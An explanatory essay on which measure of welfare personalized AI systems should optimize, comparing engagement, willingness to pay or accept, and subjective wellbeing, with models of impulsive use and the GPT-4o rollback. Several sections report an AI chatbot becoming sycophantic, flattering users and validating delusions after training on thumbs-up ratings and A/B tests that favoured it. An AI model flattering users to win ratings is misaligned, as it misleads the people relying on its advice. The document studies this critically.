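# Which measure of welfare should personalized AI systems optimize?

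## The three measures and what a personalized AI optimizes

A personalized AI system uses data about a user to adapt its output to that person. Social media feeds, assistants that remember earlier conversations and companion chatbots all work this way. Nobody can observe a person's welfare directly, so developers have to pick a signal that stands in for it. A system's target is the quantity they train or tune it to increase. Researchers have three established ways of measuring what a product does for people. They count how much people use it, put a money value on it, or ask people how they feel and how their lives are going. For social media, these measures give conflicting results, and sometimes one shows a benefit where another shows a harm.

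An invented user of a social media app scrolls for an hour a day. She would pay at most $5 a month if the app began to charge, but would want $100 to give it up for a month. After a month without it, she feels slightly better than she would have with it. Her answers are close to the medians of $5 and $99 that the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) reports from a US survey of Facebook users in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*. He also describes an experiment in which people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks ended up slightly happier than those who stayed.

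What an AI that picks this user's posts should do depends on which measure it optimizes. If it optimizes time spent, it should extend her hour on the app. If it optimizes money value, it should protect whatever she would hate to lose and can ignore most of the rest. If it optimizes how she feels, it should probably show her less or suggest that she close the app. All the facts about her can be true at once, so checking them again will not settle which measure the AI should use.

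### What each measure records

Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, session length, messages sent and return visits. A company collects this data continuously from every user without having to ask them anything. Treating engagement as evidence of welfare relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people prefer from what they choose. On this assumption, a user who opens an app again in the evening prefers what it offers to anything else she could have done with that time.

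Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to have or keep a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would accept to give it up. Sunstein asked one group the most they would pay each month if Facebook charged a fee, and a separate group the least they would accept each month to stop using it. Standard economic theory predicts the same answer to both questions, so a twentyfold gap is a puzzle.

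Either answer yields an estimate of consumer surplus, the money value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $12 for a book and buys it for $8 has a surplus of $4. The app is free, so the user's whole valuation counts as surplus. Over 30 hours of scrolling, her surplus is $5 a month by WTP, or about 17 cents an hour, and $100 a month by WTA, or about $3.33 an hour. Economists add such figures across millions of people to estimate what a free product is worth to a country, so the choice of question can greatly change the total. Both figures are positive for this user, so either way the app counts as a benefit to her.

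Subjective wellbeing (SWB) means people's own reports of states such as happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and low mood. The OECD's guidelines for national statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divide it into life evaluation (a reflective judgement of one's life or some part of it), affect (what a person feels, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (a sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). Surveys should ideally capture all three, but in practice life satisfaction dominates. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected it in national household surveys, while their questions on affect and eudaimonia still varied.

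Life satisfaction and momentary mood can diverge. A life-satisfaction question asks a person to judge her life as a whole, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. Mood questions work best when they cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours, because people recall feelings poorly. The invented user might enjoy nearly every video she watches but look back over the year and think she wasted those evenings. If developers tuned her feed to her mood at the end of each session, her mood score could rise while her life satisfaction fell. To keep her case simple, suppose that both rise a little during her month away.

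Researchers usually measure the size of such changes in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of an outcome across people. They take the average score of those who left the app, subtract the average of those who stayed, and divide by the SD. If life satisfaction averages 7.2 among the leavers and 7.0 among the stayers, and the SD is 2 points, the effect is 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of 0.5 SD moves her to about the 69th.

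The unit lets us compare results from a happiness scale and an anxiety questionnaire that use different points, but it doesn't show who gained. An average gain of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that one person in ten improved by a full SD and the rest not at all. The two cases would call for very different treatment of any particular user. An effect this small is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group. We know the invented user's gain only because we made her up. A real system that tracked one person for a month could not tell such a change from her ordinary ups and downs.

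### Two kinds of choice

WTA and engagement both rest on choices, though people sometimes contrast them because WTA looks like a considered verdict on a product. When the user asks for $100, she states what she would do if someone made her an offer, and when experimenters really pay people to switch off their accounts, the decision has consequences. WTA records one deliberate decision, with a price attached, to keep the whole app for a month or give it up entirely. Engagement adds up many small decisions that have no price and get little thought, such as whether to swipe once more.

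Suppose that $90 of the user's $100 a month is for a family group chat that takes her five minutes a day. The other 55 minutes are worth $10 a month to her. A target based on time would put nearly all its weight on those 55 minutes. WTA gets the proportions right, but a single figure for the whole app doesn't help a ranking system decide which post to show next. That figure could also stay at $100 while the feed got steadily worse, as long as her family stayed in the chat.

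Engagement and WTA are both based on her choices, so habit or the fear of missing what her friends are doing could inflate both her hour a day and her price for stopping. A high WTA is therefore weaker evidence that her high engagement reflects her welfare than a similar result from a measure not based on choice would be.

People can also decide in advance what they would like their feed to contain. This comes closer than in-the-moment behavior to reflective preference, which is what a person wants after thinking it over with relevant information. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds around values they chose, and the order of posts in those feeds did not correlate with the order in their existing engagement-based feeds. If the invented user were asked on a quiet Sunday, she might say she wants twenty minutes a day and mostly posts from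 her friends. Her answer would also be evidence about her preferences, and it would conflict with the evidence from her weekday evenings.

### How a target enters a system

In a feed, the target enters mainly through the ranking score. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes the method in the source code that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost, click, linger on it, follow its author and so on. It also predicts how likely she is to mark the post as uninteresting, mute or block the author, or report it. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

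score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action, positive for a like and negative for a block.

The ranking depends heavily on how much weight each kind of engagement gets, even when the predictions about the user stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a political provocation and a 5% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the provocation 0.54, so the provocation ranks first. If a like and a reply each count 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the provocation 0.09, so the photo ranks first.

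Choosing how much weight to give replies means deciding what a reply shows about the user, and evidence from X suggests that the usual reading, that the user wants more such posts, is often wrong. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users who had completed a values questionnaire. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. According to Stanford HAI's account of the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people engage more with what they disagree with, and the algorithm responds to an angry reply by showing more such posts. Companies also have their own reasons to keep optimizing engagement. The young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*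 (2026) thought that engagement persists as a metric because it suits the platforms' incentives, regardless of what users value.

Developers set a chatbot's target through training, since it has no stock of posts to rank. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the finished model, much as the weights in a feed shape its ranking.

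Companies check a model after training it. One check is the A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It also runs the model on fixed sets of test questions and has experienced staff talk to it.

Training makes many small adjustments to a system, each favouring whatever raises the training signal, including behaviour nobody intended. A measure used only for checking affects the system only when someone reads the result and decides whether to release the system, and this limited influence keeps the measure informative. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings through flattery, more thumbs-up ratings will not expose the problem, but a survey that asks users a month later how they are doing might.

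The separation between target and test is easy to lose. A company that tries fifty versions of a feed and keeps the one with the most return visits has made return visits a target, even if no model was trained on them. The same measure can also be used for both training and testing. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal and also used thumbs ratings in its A/B tests. The test results looked good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI blamed a combination of several changes, so the ratings do not fully explain the problem. Still, a test that uses the same signal as training is weak evidence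 that a model is free of the faults that signal rewards.

The measures also suit different roles for practical reasons. A feed has to score every post, and engagement provides a score within seconds. A wellbeing survey takes weeks and gives an average for a large group, so it is much better suited to checking a system than to ranking posts. Companies mix the measures when they describe their aims. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. Return visits are a form of engagement, and a subscription is a direct sign of WTP. OpenAI does not specify there which of these it uses in training and which it uses only as checks.

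### What welfare is and how to measure it

The choice of measure depends on the philosophical question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted the main answers into three families, and philosophers still use his division.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. A standard objection is that people want some things out of ignorance or compulsion, and many defenders reply by counting only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. AI assistants complicate this further because they could satisfy a user's desires partly by changing them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) foresees people turning to assistants as counsellors and companions, and for help in choosing life goals, which would give assistants the opportunity to influence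 what their users want.

According to hedonism, welfare is good experience, meaning more pleasure and less suffering. In a well-known 1974 objection, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give anyone a lifetime of delightful but illusory experiences. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Someone has to write the list, and the person it is applied to may reject what is on it. This objection is stronger when a developer builds the list into a product that millions of people use.

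These are theories of what welfare is. Engagement, WTP, WTA and SWB are evidence about it, and each theory can use several of them. Someone who thinks welfare is the satisfaction of preferences might choose engagement, WTA or a feed that users configure, depending on which she thinks best reflects what people really want. She could also use life satisfaction, if she believes that people judge their lives by how far they have got what they wanted. A hedonist would turn first to reports of mood. Where none exist, he might accept WTA instead, assuming that people know which products make them feel good. The invented user doesn't fit that assumption, since she demands $100 to go through a month that leaves her feeling better.

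Measuring welfare with a list of goods requires several instruments. The OECD's broader framework is roughly such a list, placing SWB beside income, health, knowledge and skills, safety and social connections. A month away from Facebook could count as a gain on one item and a loss on another, since the people who left it in the experiment that Sunstein describes felt better but knew less about politics.

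The argument that the app harms the invented user because she feels better without it therefore depends on two claims, and a critic can reject either one. He can doubt that her answers accurately describe her experience. Or he can accept her answers but deny that her experience is all that counts, because the app keeps her in touch with people she cares about and she thinks that is worth a slightly lower mood. The argument for showing her more of what she clicks on also depends on two claims, that her clicks show what she wants and that getting what she wants is what makes her life go well.

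## The case for following what people do

Economists have long accepted, as a working rule, that each person decides what is good for her and that everyone else should treat her choices as the evidence. This principle is called consumer sovereignty. A personalized AI that follows it learns what each user does and gives her more of what she chooses.

The case for following what people do draws partly on John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A user might know that her sister is about to have a baby, that work went badly today, and that she already read the top story on her feed this morning. No designer could guess these things or would ask about them in a survey, but they all affect what she taps. A ranking system that learns from her taps uses this knowledge without anyone having to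 collect it.

A user who watches a ten-minute video gives up time she could have spent elsewhere, but she gives up nothing by telling a survey that she would like more science documentaries. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what people from seven large platforms had learned about signals such as surveys. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often drew significantly different answers, and it was hard to get people to choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. Kinds of engagement that take more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to be better predictors than other engagement of whether a user would keep coming back.

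Behavioural data are the only data that are plentiful for every user. A platform can survey only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, so it has to train a model to predict the other answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Settings that users adjust by hand also provide little data, because on most platforms at most a few percent of users ever change them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. This result also weakens the case for following behaviour, since a choice that depends so heavily on the default is poor evidence of what people want.

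The last argument is that if a company stops following behaviour, someone on its staff has to decide which content is good for people. Surveying users does not necessarily prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but Facebook made that judgement first and then found a question to support it.

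Engagement ranking also does well by its own standard, which is how much people use the app. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed, and over the next three months their time in the app fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms reported that users with chronological feeds also came back less often. These users had the same app and friends as everyone else but chose to use the app less. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, because the standard feeds also contained many adjustments for quality.

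### A user who cannot stop

In *On Liberty*'s terms, the user is the best judge of her own interests, but she may not act on her own judgement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that aims only to make its users happy and follows their behaviour, yet makes them worse off. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping he would move it.

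In the model, a user looks at items one after another. Part of her is impulsive and acts first, and part of her is reflective and can look ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues call these parts system 1 and system 2, and they count only the reflective part's utility as her welfare. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes, her outside option.
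- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self wants more.
- p is the probability that an item catches her impulsive self, which moves her on to the next item before she considers leaving.

Her session has two phases. In the first, she is still interested, and with each item she gains v and gives up W. After each item, she has had enough with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If q is 0.8, that probability is one in five, and she wants five items on average.

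In the second phase she would like to leave, but can do so only when impulse does not carry her on. With probability p she watches at least one unwanted item, with probability p² at least two, and so on. The average number is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each of these items gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

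expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the unwanted items she will end up watching. If her expected utility is below zero, she doesn't open it, and both utility and session length are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 2, so an item she wants is worth twice as much as the alternative. The table starts from a feed with no impulsive pull, then changes one quantity at a time.

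| Feed | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly hard to stop | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| So hard to stop that she stays away | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

Raising q to 0.9 doubles both her session, from 5 items to 10, and her utility. Raising p to 5/6 instead also doubles her session, but leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app. The platform observes how long she stays but not her utility, so an A/B test that compared session lengths would score the two changes as equally good.

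Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing a platform can vary, maximizing engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. Rearranging the two formulas shows why:

utility = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

The first term, the total value of the items she wanted, is 10 in the example and does not depend on p. Each extra item therefore just lowers her utility by 1, so her utility is 10 minus the length of her session. As long as her utility is positive, the platform can get a longer session by raising p slightly. If it raises p too far, she quits and the session length drops to zero. The session is therefore longest when she gains exactly nothing by visiting, which here happens at 10 items and p = 5/6.

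A monopolist who knew exactly what each buyer would pay could similarly take all of the buyers' surplus. But this platform has no use for the time it takes from her. It lengthens her sessions because it believes that long sessions mean happy users, and the data appear to confirm this until she deletes her account.

The proof holds only when nothing else changes along with p, which is rarely true of real content. A funny video, for example, can be both harder to stop watching and better to watch. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, while q stays at 0.8. The user is then best off at a p of about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a utility of 6.5, and she would be worse off at a p of 0. A platform that maximized engagement would raise p further, to about 0.905, where her sessions would last 14.5 items and her utility would again be zero.

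Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even without impulsive use. Suppose p stays at 0, and a platform replaces one short, clear instructional video with a long series, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and v falls from 2 to 1.4. Sessions double to 10 items, but utility falls from 5 to 4. The user never does anything she regrets, because every part is still worth slightly more to her than the alternative. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over ten messages would produce the same pattern. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best outcome available if no content has much impulsive pull and all of it has roughly equal value.

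Whether the model counts against a real product therefore depends on how large p is there. The paper doesn't measure p on any platform, but it suggests ways to estimate it. A platform could insert a pause into the feed and count how many users leave then. The pause gives the reflective self a chance to act, so users who were only stuck will leave and those who still want more will carry on. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, and the share of users who leave when one appears would be a rough gauge of p for a chatbot.

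A defender of using behaviour as the measure can also reject the way the model counts welfare. It gives every item watched on impulse a value of zero, because the reflective self has lost interest. But if the user enjoys the sixth video as much as she would have enjoyed doing something else, she loses nothing by staying. The self who planned to watch five videos does not obviously have more authority than the self who is laughing at the sixth, though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she does. Someone who thinks that welfare is pleasant experience would want to know how the user felt during those extra items, which session length doesn't measure either.

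### Return visits and decisions to quit

The more promising reply accepts the model but uses a better behavioural signal. In the model, impulse determines how long a user stays, but she decides on reflection whether to come at all. Whether she returns or quits should therefore be better evidence of her welfare than how long she stays. OpenAI reasons this way when it says it tracks whether people return to ChatGPT because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

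A single user's visits are a weak signal of her welfare. She visits as long as her utility is not negative, so her visits show only that the app does not make her worse off. In the table, raising p from 0 to 3/4 reduces her utility by three-fifths, but she still visits every time.

Return visits are more informative across many users, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Suppose that W varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 across users, with v still at 2. If the platform raises q to 0.9, sessions grow to 10 items and everyone keeps coming. If it raises p to 5/6 instead, sessions also grow to 10 items, but the half of users with the best alternatives stop coming. The number of visitors therefore distinguishes the two changes, even though session length is the same. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern with different numbers, and they interpret long sessions combined with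 falling participation as a sign of junk food.

However, this warning comes late. As the platform raises p from 0 to 0.625, sessions grow from 5 items to about 6.7, and nobody quits because even the user with the best alternative still breaks even. Total viewing, with absent users counted as zero, also peaks at p = 0.625, so a platform that maximized it would stop there. That is much better than continuing until only the users with the worst alternatives remained, but the average user's utility would already have fallen by about a third, from 5 to 3.3, before anyone quit.

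Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find it unsatisfactory that users in this model either come or stay away. In their own model, people come more often or less often depending on how earlier sessions went. Each session raises the rate at which a user returns, and the effect then fades:

return rate = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

Here μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. a₁ and a₂ are the expected numbers of further visits that a session triggers through impulse and through usefulness, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which those effects fade. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂. If the pull of a gossip video halves every day and the benefit of a good recipe halves every two weeks, then after one week the video has less than 1% of its initial effect on her return rate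 and the recipe has 71%. A visit a week later is therefore much better evidence of usefulness than a visit the next morning.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, prove that under mild conditions the timing of visits is enough to tell the two effects apart. They recover both effects in simulated data, where recommendations based on the usefulness part give users far more utility than recommendations based on engagement. They have not tested the method on real users, and it depends heavily on the assumption about fading. They acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction. A habit that takes months to fade would look like usefulness in this model, and the system would then reinforce it.

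Field experiments give some support to the case for following what people do. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of its measures against clickbait and other low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was above that of a comparison group. In both cases the effect on behaviour reversed over time, in the direction a critic of clickbait would have hoped for.

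The waiting times are a practical problem because platforms typically run experiments for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature. Long-run use is also still only a measure of how much people use a product, so neither experiment shows that the users' lives went better. Changes to ranking usually affect general wellbeing too little for experiments to detect.

### What it costs to steer an algorithm

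If a feed gets a user's preferences wrong, she could in principle correct it by refusing to engage with what she doesn't want to see again. A defender of behaviour as the measure of welfare might then argue that users who never do this are content with what they get. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much patience a user needs to steer a feed this way.

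The user in Shirali's model also has two parts, with slightly different roles. Her reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm chooses between two kinds of item to maximize total engagement. One kind is tempting and holds all users for longer. Some users get more out of the other kind, while the rest really prefer the tempting one. After each response, the algorithm updates its estimate of which type the user is.

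Take a user who is better served by the less tempting kind, and suppose that a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a rewarding one for five. She has to turn down the tempting items more than half the time before they bring in less engagement than the rewarding ones. Each refusal also costs her whatever she would have got from the item. If people like her are rare enough among the platform's users, occasional refusals will not shift the algorithm at all, and she has to refuse every tempting item until it changes course. In that case, refusing is worth the cost only if

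horizon > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

where r_b is her reward from a rewarding item, r_a is her reward from a tempting one, and the horizon is roughly how many future interactions she takes into account. With rewards of 10 and 8, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9, she has to look more than 10 ahead. If her horizon is shorter than that, her best course is to engage with everything, and the algorithm goes on serving her tempting items.

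She then behaves exactly like someone who prefers them. Her failure to steer the feed shows only that steering wasn't worth the effort, so the defender can't treat it as evidence that she is content. The defender can fairly reply that the required horizon is longest when the two kinds of item are almost equally good for her, which is also when she loses least from each wrong item. But the losses add up over years of use, and they fall on people whose tastes are unusual for the platform.

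A button for showing disinterest can help. A user who makes the small effort to click it can reveal what sort of user she is without giving up every tempting item. With rewards of 10 and 8, the same ten and five minutes, and a click that lowers her payoff by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The click carries information because it takes effort and brings no direct reward, which is the defender's own point about behaviour that requires sacrifice. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook used clicks on the "x" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, its survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. But few people use such controls, although one platform found ways to raise participation as much as tenfold.

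Shirali assumes that users know what they would get from each item and that the algorithm knows how users behave. These assumptions probably make steering look easier than it is. A platform may also have little reason to make steering easier. In simulations for *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who adapted by clicking less were better off in most settings than users who did not adapt, while the platform gained most from users who kept clicking at a fixed rate.

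The same difficulty can arise with chatbots. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings and so delays their progress. A client could steer it only by ending conversations she finds comforting, at a time when she may be least able to do so.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Chatbot users can also rate answers directly, and OpenAI used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It had good reason to, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the ratings, combined with other changes in the update such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI found no evidence that it does so in general.

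OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions gave results as favourable as the A/B tests, but none of the checks before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since called its decision to side with the users over the uneasy testers "the wrong call."

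Within two days of the release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, showed that the model was not behaving as intended. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped expose it once the model was in general use and people could complain in their own words.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This is close to the defender's reply that the company was right to follow its users and only needed to follow them for longer.

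Later reporting makes that harder to accept. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the first signs of trouble to March, when the company's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that a version internally labelled "HH" came out ahead in A/B tests for the April update because users returned to it more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic. If this is right, users' return rate favoured the flattering version, though it should have protected them from flattery.

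The case does not show that return visits always fail as a measure of welfare. OpenAI's accounts do not say how long the tests ran, and Agarwal and colleagues would expect a short test to measure mostly impulse. A year of data might have counted against the flattering model, as two years of data counted against Facebook's clickbait. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so OpenAI could hardly have waited a year.

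Flattery is also harder for users to recognize on reflection than impulse. The user who scrolls for too long knows, on reflection, that she has had enough. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, and hears that her plan is brilliant, may be just as pleased with the answer a week later. She asked because she didn't know, so she is in a poor position to judge the reply. Economists call goods like this credence goods, and the standard example is a car repair that the owner can't check even after paying for it. By Mill's argument, she has authority over what she wants from her working life, but much less over whether the advice was sound. Her thumbs-up and her return visit both combine what she wants with her judgment of the advice.

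OpenAI has continued to rely on behaviour. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, it was aiming to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. It has also kept trying to make ChatGPT contradict people when they are wrong. That work was still under way when the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus covered it in *Egy korszak véget ér* in October 2026. The clearest change was to its release process. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch based on its staff's qualitative judgement, even when the A/B tests look good. Its staff now have to decide what a good answer is, against users' ratings if necessary, a decision that following behaviour was supposed to spare them.

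## The case for asking what people would need to be paid

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform could lengthen its user's sessions until she gained nothing by visiting, yet the platform would see only success in its data. Asking what she would need to be paid to stay away for a month would reveal the problem, because her reflective self would accept a dollar, knowing that she had nothing to lose. That amount, her willingness to accept (WTA), measures how much she would lose without the product.

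Willingness to accept (WTA) and observed behaviour both leave the judgement to the user, but WTA also shows how strongly she feels. Two apps that she opens equally often look the same in a log of visits, though she might give up one for $2 and refuse $200 for the other. Her price can also reflect things that a question about her mood would miss, such as staying in touch with her family or doing her job well.

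### What the two prices measure

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, define WTA and willingness to pay (WTP) as the changes in income that leave a person equally well off. With U for her utility and y for her income:

U(with the app, y − WTP) = U(without the app, y)

U(with the app, y) = U(without the app, y + WTA)

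Suppose the invented user who would pay $5 a month for her app, but wants $100 to give it up, has an income of $3,000 a month. Her WTP means she would be as well off with the app and $2,995 as without it and $3,000. Her WTA means she would be as well off without the app and $3,100 as with it and $3,000. The two measures have different starting points: WTP measures the gain from getting the app when she doesn't have it, and WTA measures the loss from giving it up when she does.

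Economists therefore tend to use WTA for goods that people already have. According to *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* (Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith, 2016), WTA is the natural choice when a change would harm people who have some right to keep what they have. WTA can also be more practical. In the auctions described in *How much is social media worth?*, participants already had free access to Facebook, so the researchers could not sell it to them and had them bid for compensation to give it up instead.

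For a long time, most economists distrusted WTA answers. In 1993, an expert panel advising a US government agency on environmental damage recommended WTP as the "conservative choice" because it gave lower figures. Whittington and colleagues object that a conservative figure may be too low.

A developer deciding whether to add memory to an assistant should ask what users would pay for it (WTP), and one deciding whether to remove it should ask what users would need to be paid to give it up (WTA). If the second amount is far larger, the developer could reach the odd conclusion that memory isn't worth building but, once built, isn't worth removing.

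When people pay for a product, their WTA is already net of the price. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. A subscriber who values an assistant at $50 a month and pays $20 for it therefore loses only $30 by giving it up. Her WTA is $30, which is also her consumer surplus.

### How to get an honest price

Someone who is asked for her price might exaggerate it in the hope of a bigger payment. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism (1964) removes this incentive. The participant states the least she would accept to give up the app for a month. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is higher than her figure, she receives the drawn price and must give up the app. If it is lower, she keeps the app and receives nothing.

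Her figure affects whether the deal goes ahead but not the price she is paid if it does. Suppose her true WTA is $100. If she says $150 and the experimenter draws $120, she keeps the app and misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she says $60 and the experimenter draws $80, she has to give up the app for $20 less than it is worth to her. If the drawn price doesn't fall between her figure and her true WTA, lying makes no difference, so she can never gain by it.

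But small errors cost her little. If the draw is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $200, stating a figure b instead of her true price of $100 costs her (b − 100)²/400 on average. Saying $150 costs her $6.25, but saying $110 costs only 25 cents, so she has little reason to work out her price to the dollar. She also has to understand the rules and predict what a month without the app would be like.

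Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this lottery with 139 students in a European laboratory, where they could explain it in detail. For large online surveys they preferred a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as $50 to give up Facebook for a month. A respondent gains nothing by lying here either, if the experimenters will carry out her choice. Each answer shows only whether her WTA is above or below the offer, so researchers vary the offer across thousands of people and estimate the distribution. When they compared the two methods for valuing Facebook in the laboratory, more students refused low offers in the lottery, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to higher offers.

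### From national accounts to products

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) popularized the method in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. They wanted to fill a gap in national statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people spend, so a free encyclopedia adds almost nothing to it, and GDP can even fall when people switch from a printed encyclopedia to a free one.

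In 2016 and 2017, researchers offered representative samples of US Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to leave the site for a month. They promised to carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and to pay only after verifying that the person had stayed away. The median willingness to accept (WTA), the least a user would take to leave for the month, was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the value had really fallen. People who had more Facebook friends or spent more time on the site wanted more money.

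In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' laboratory sample, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, €2.17 for Snapchat and nothing for Twitter. Students said they valued WhatsApp so highly because they used it to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. In a much larger survey, with about 65,000 hypothetical answers, the median value of a year's access in 2017 was $17,530 for all search engines, $8,414 for email and only $322 for all social media. The researchers suggest that search and email rank so high partly because many people need them for work.

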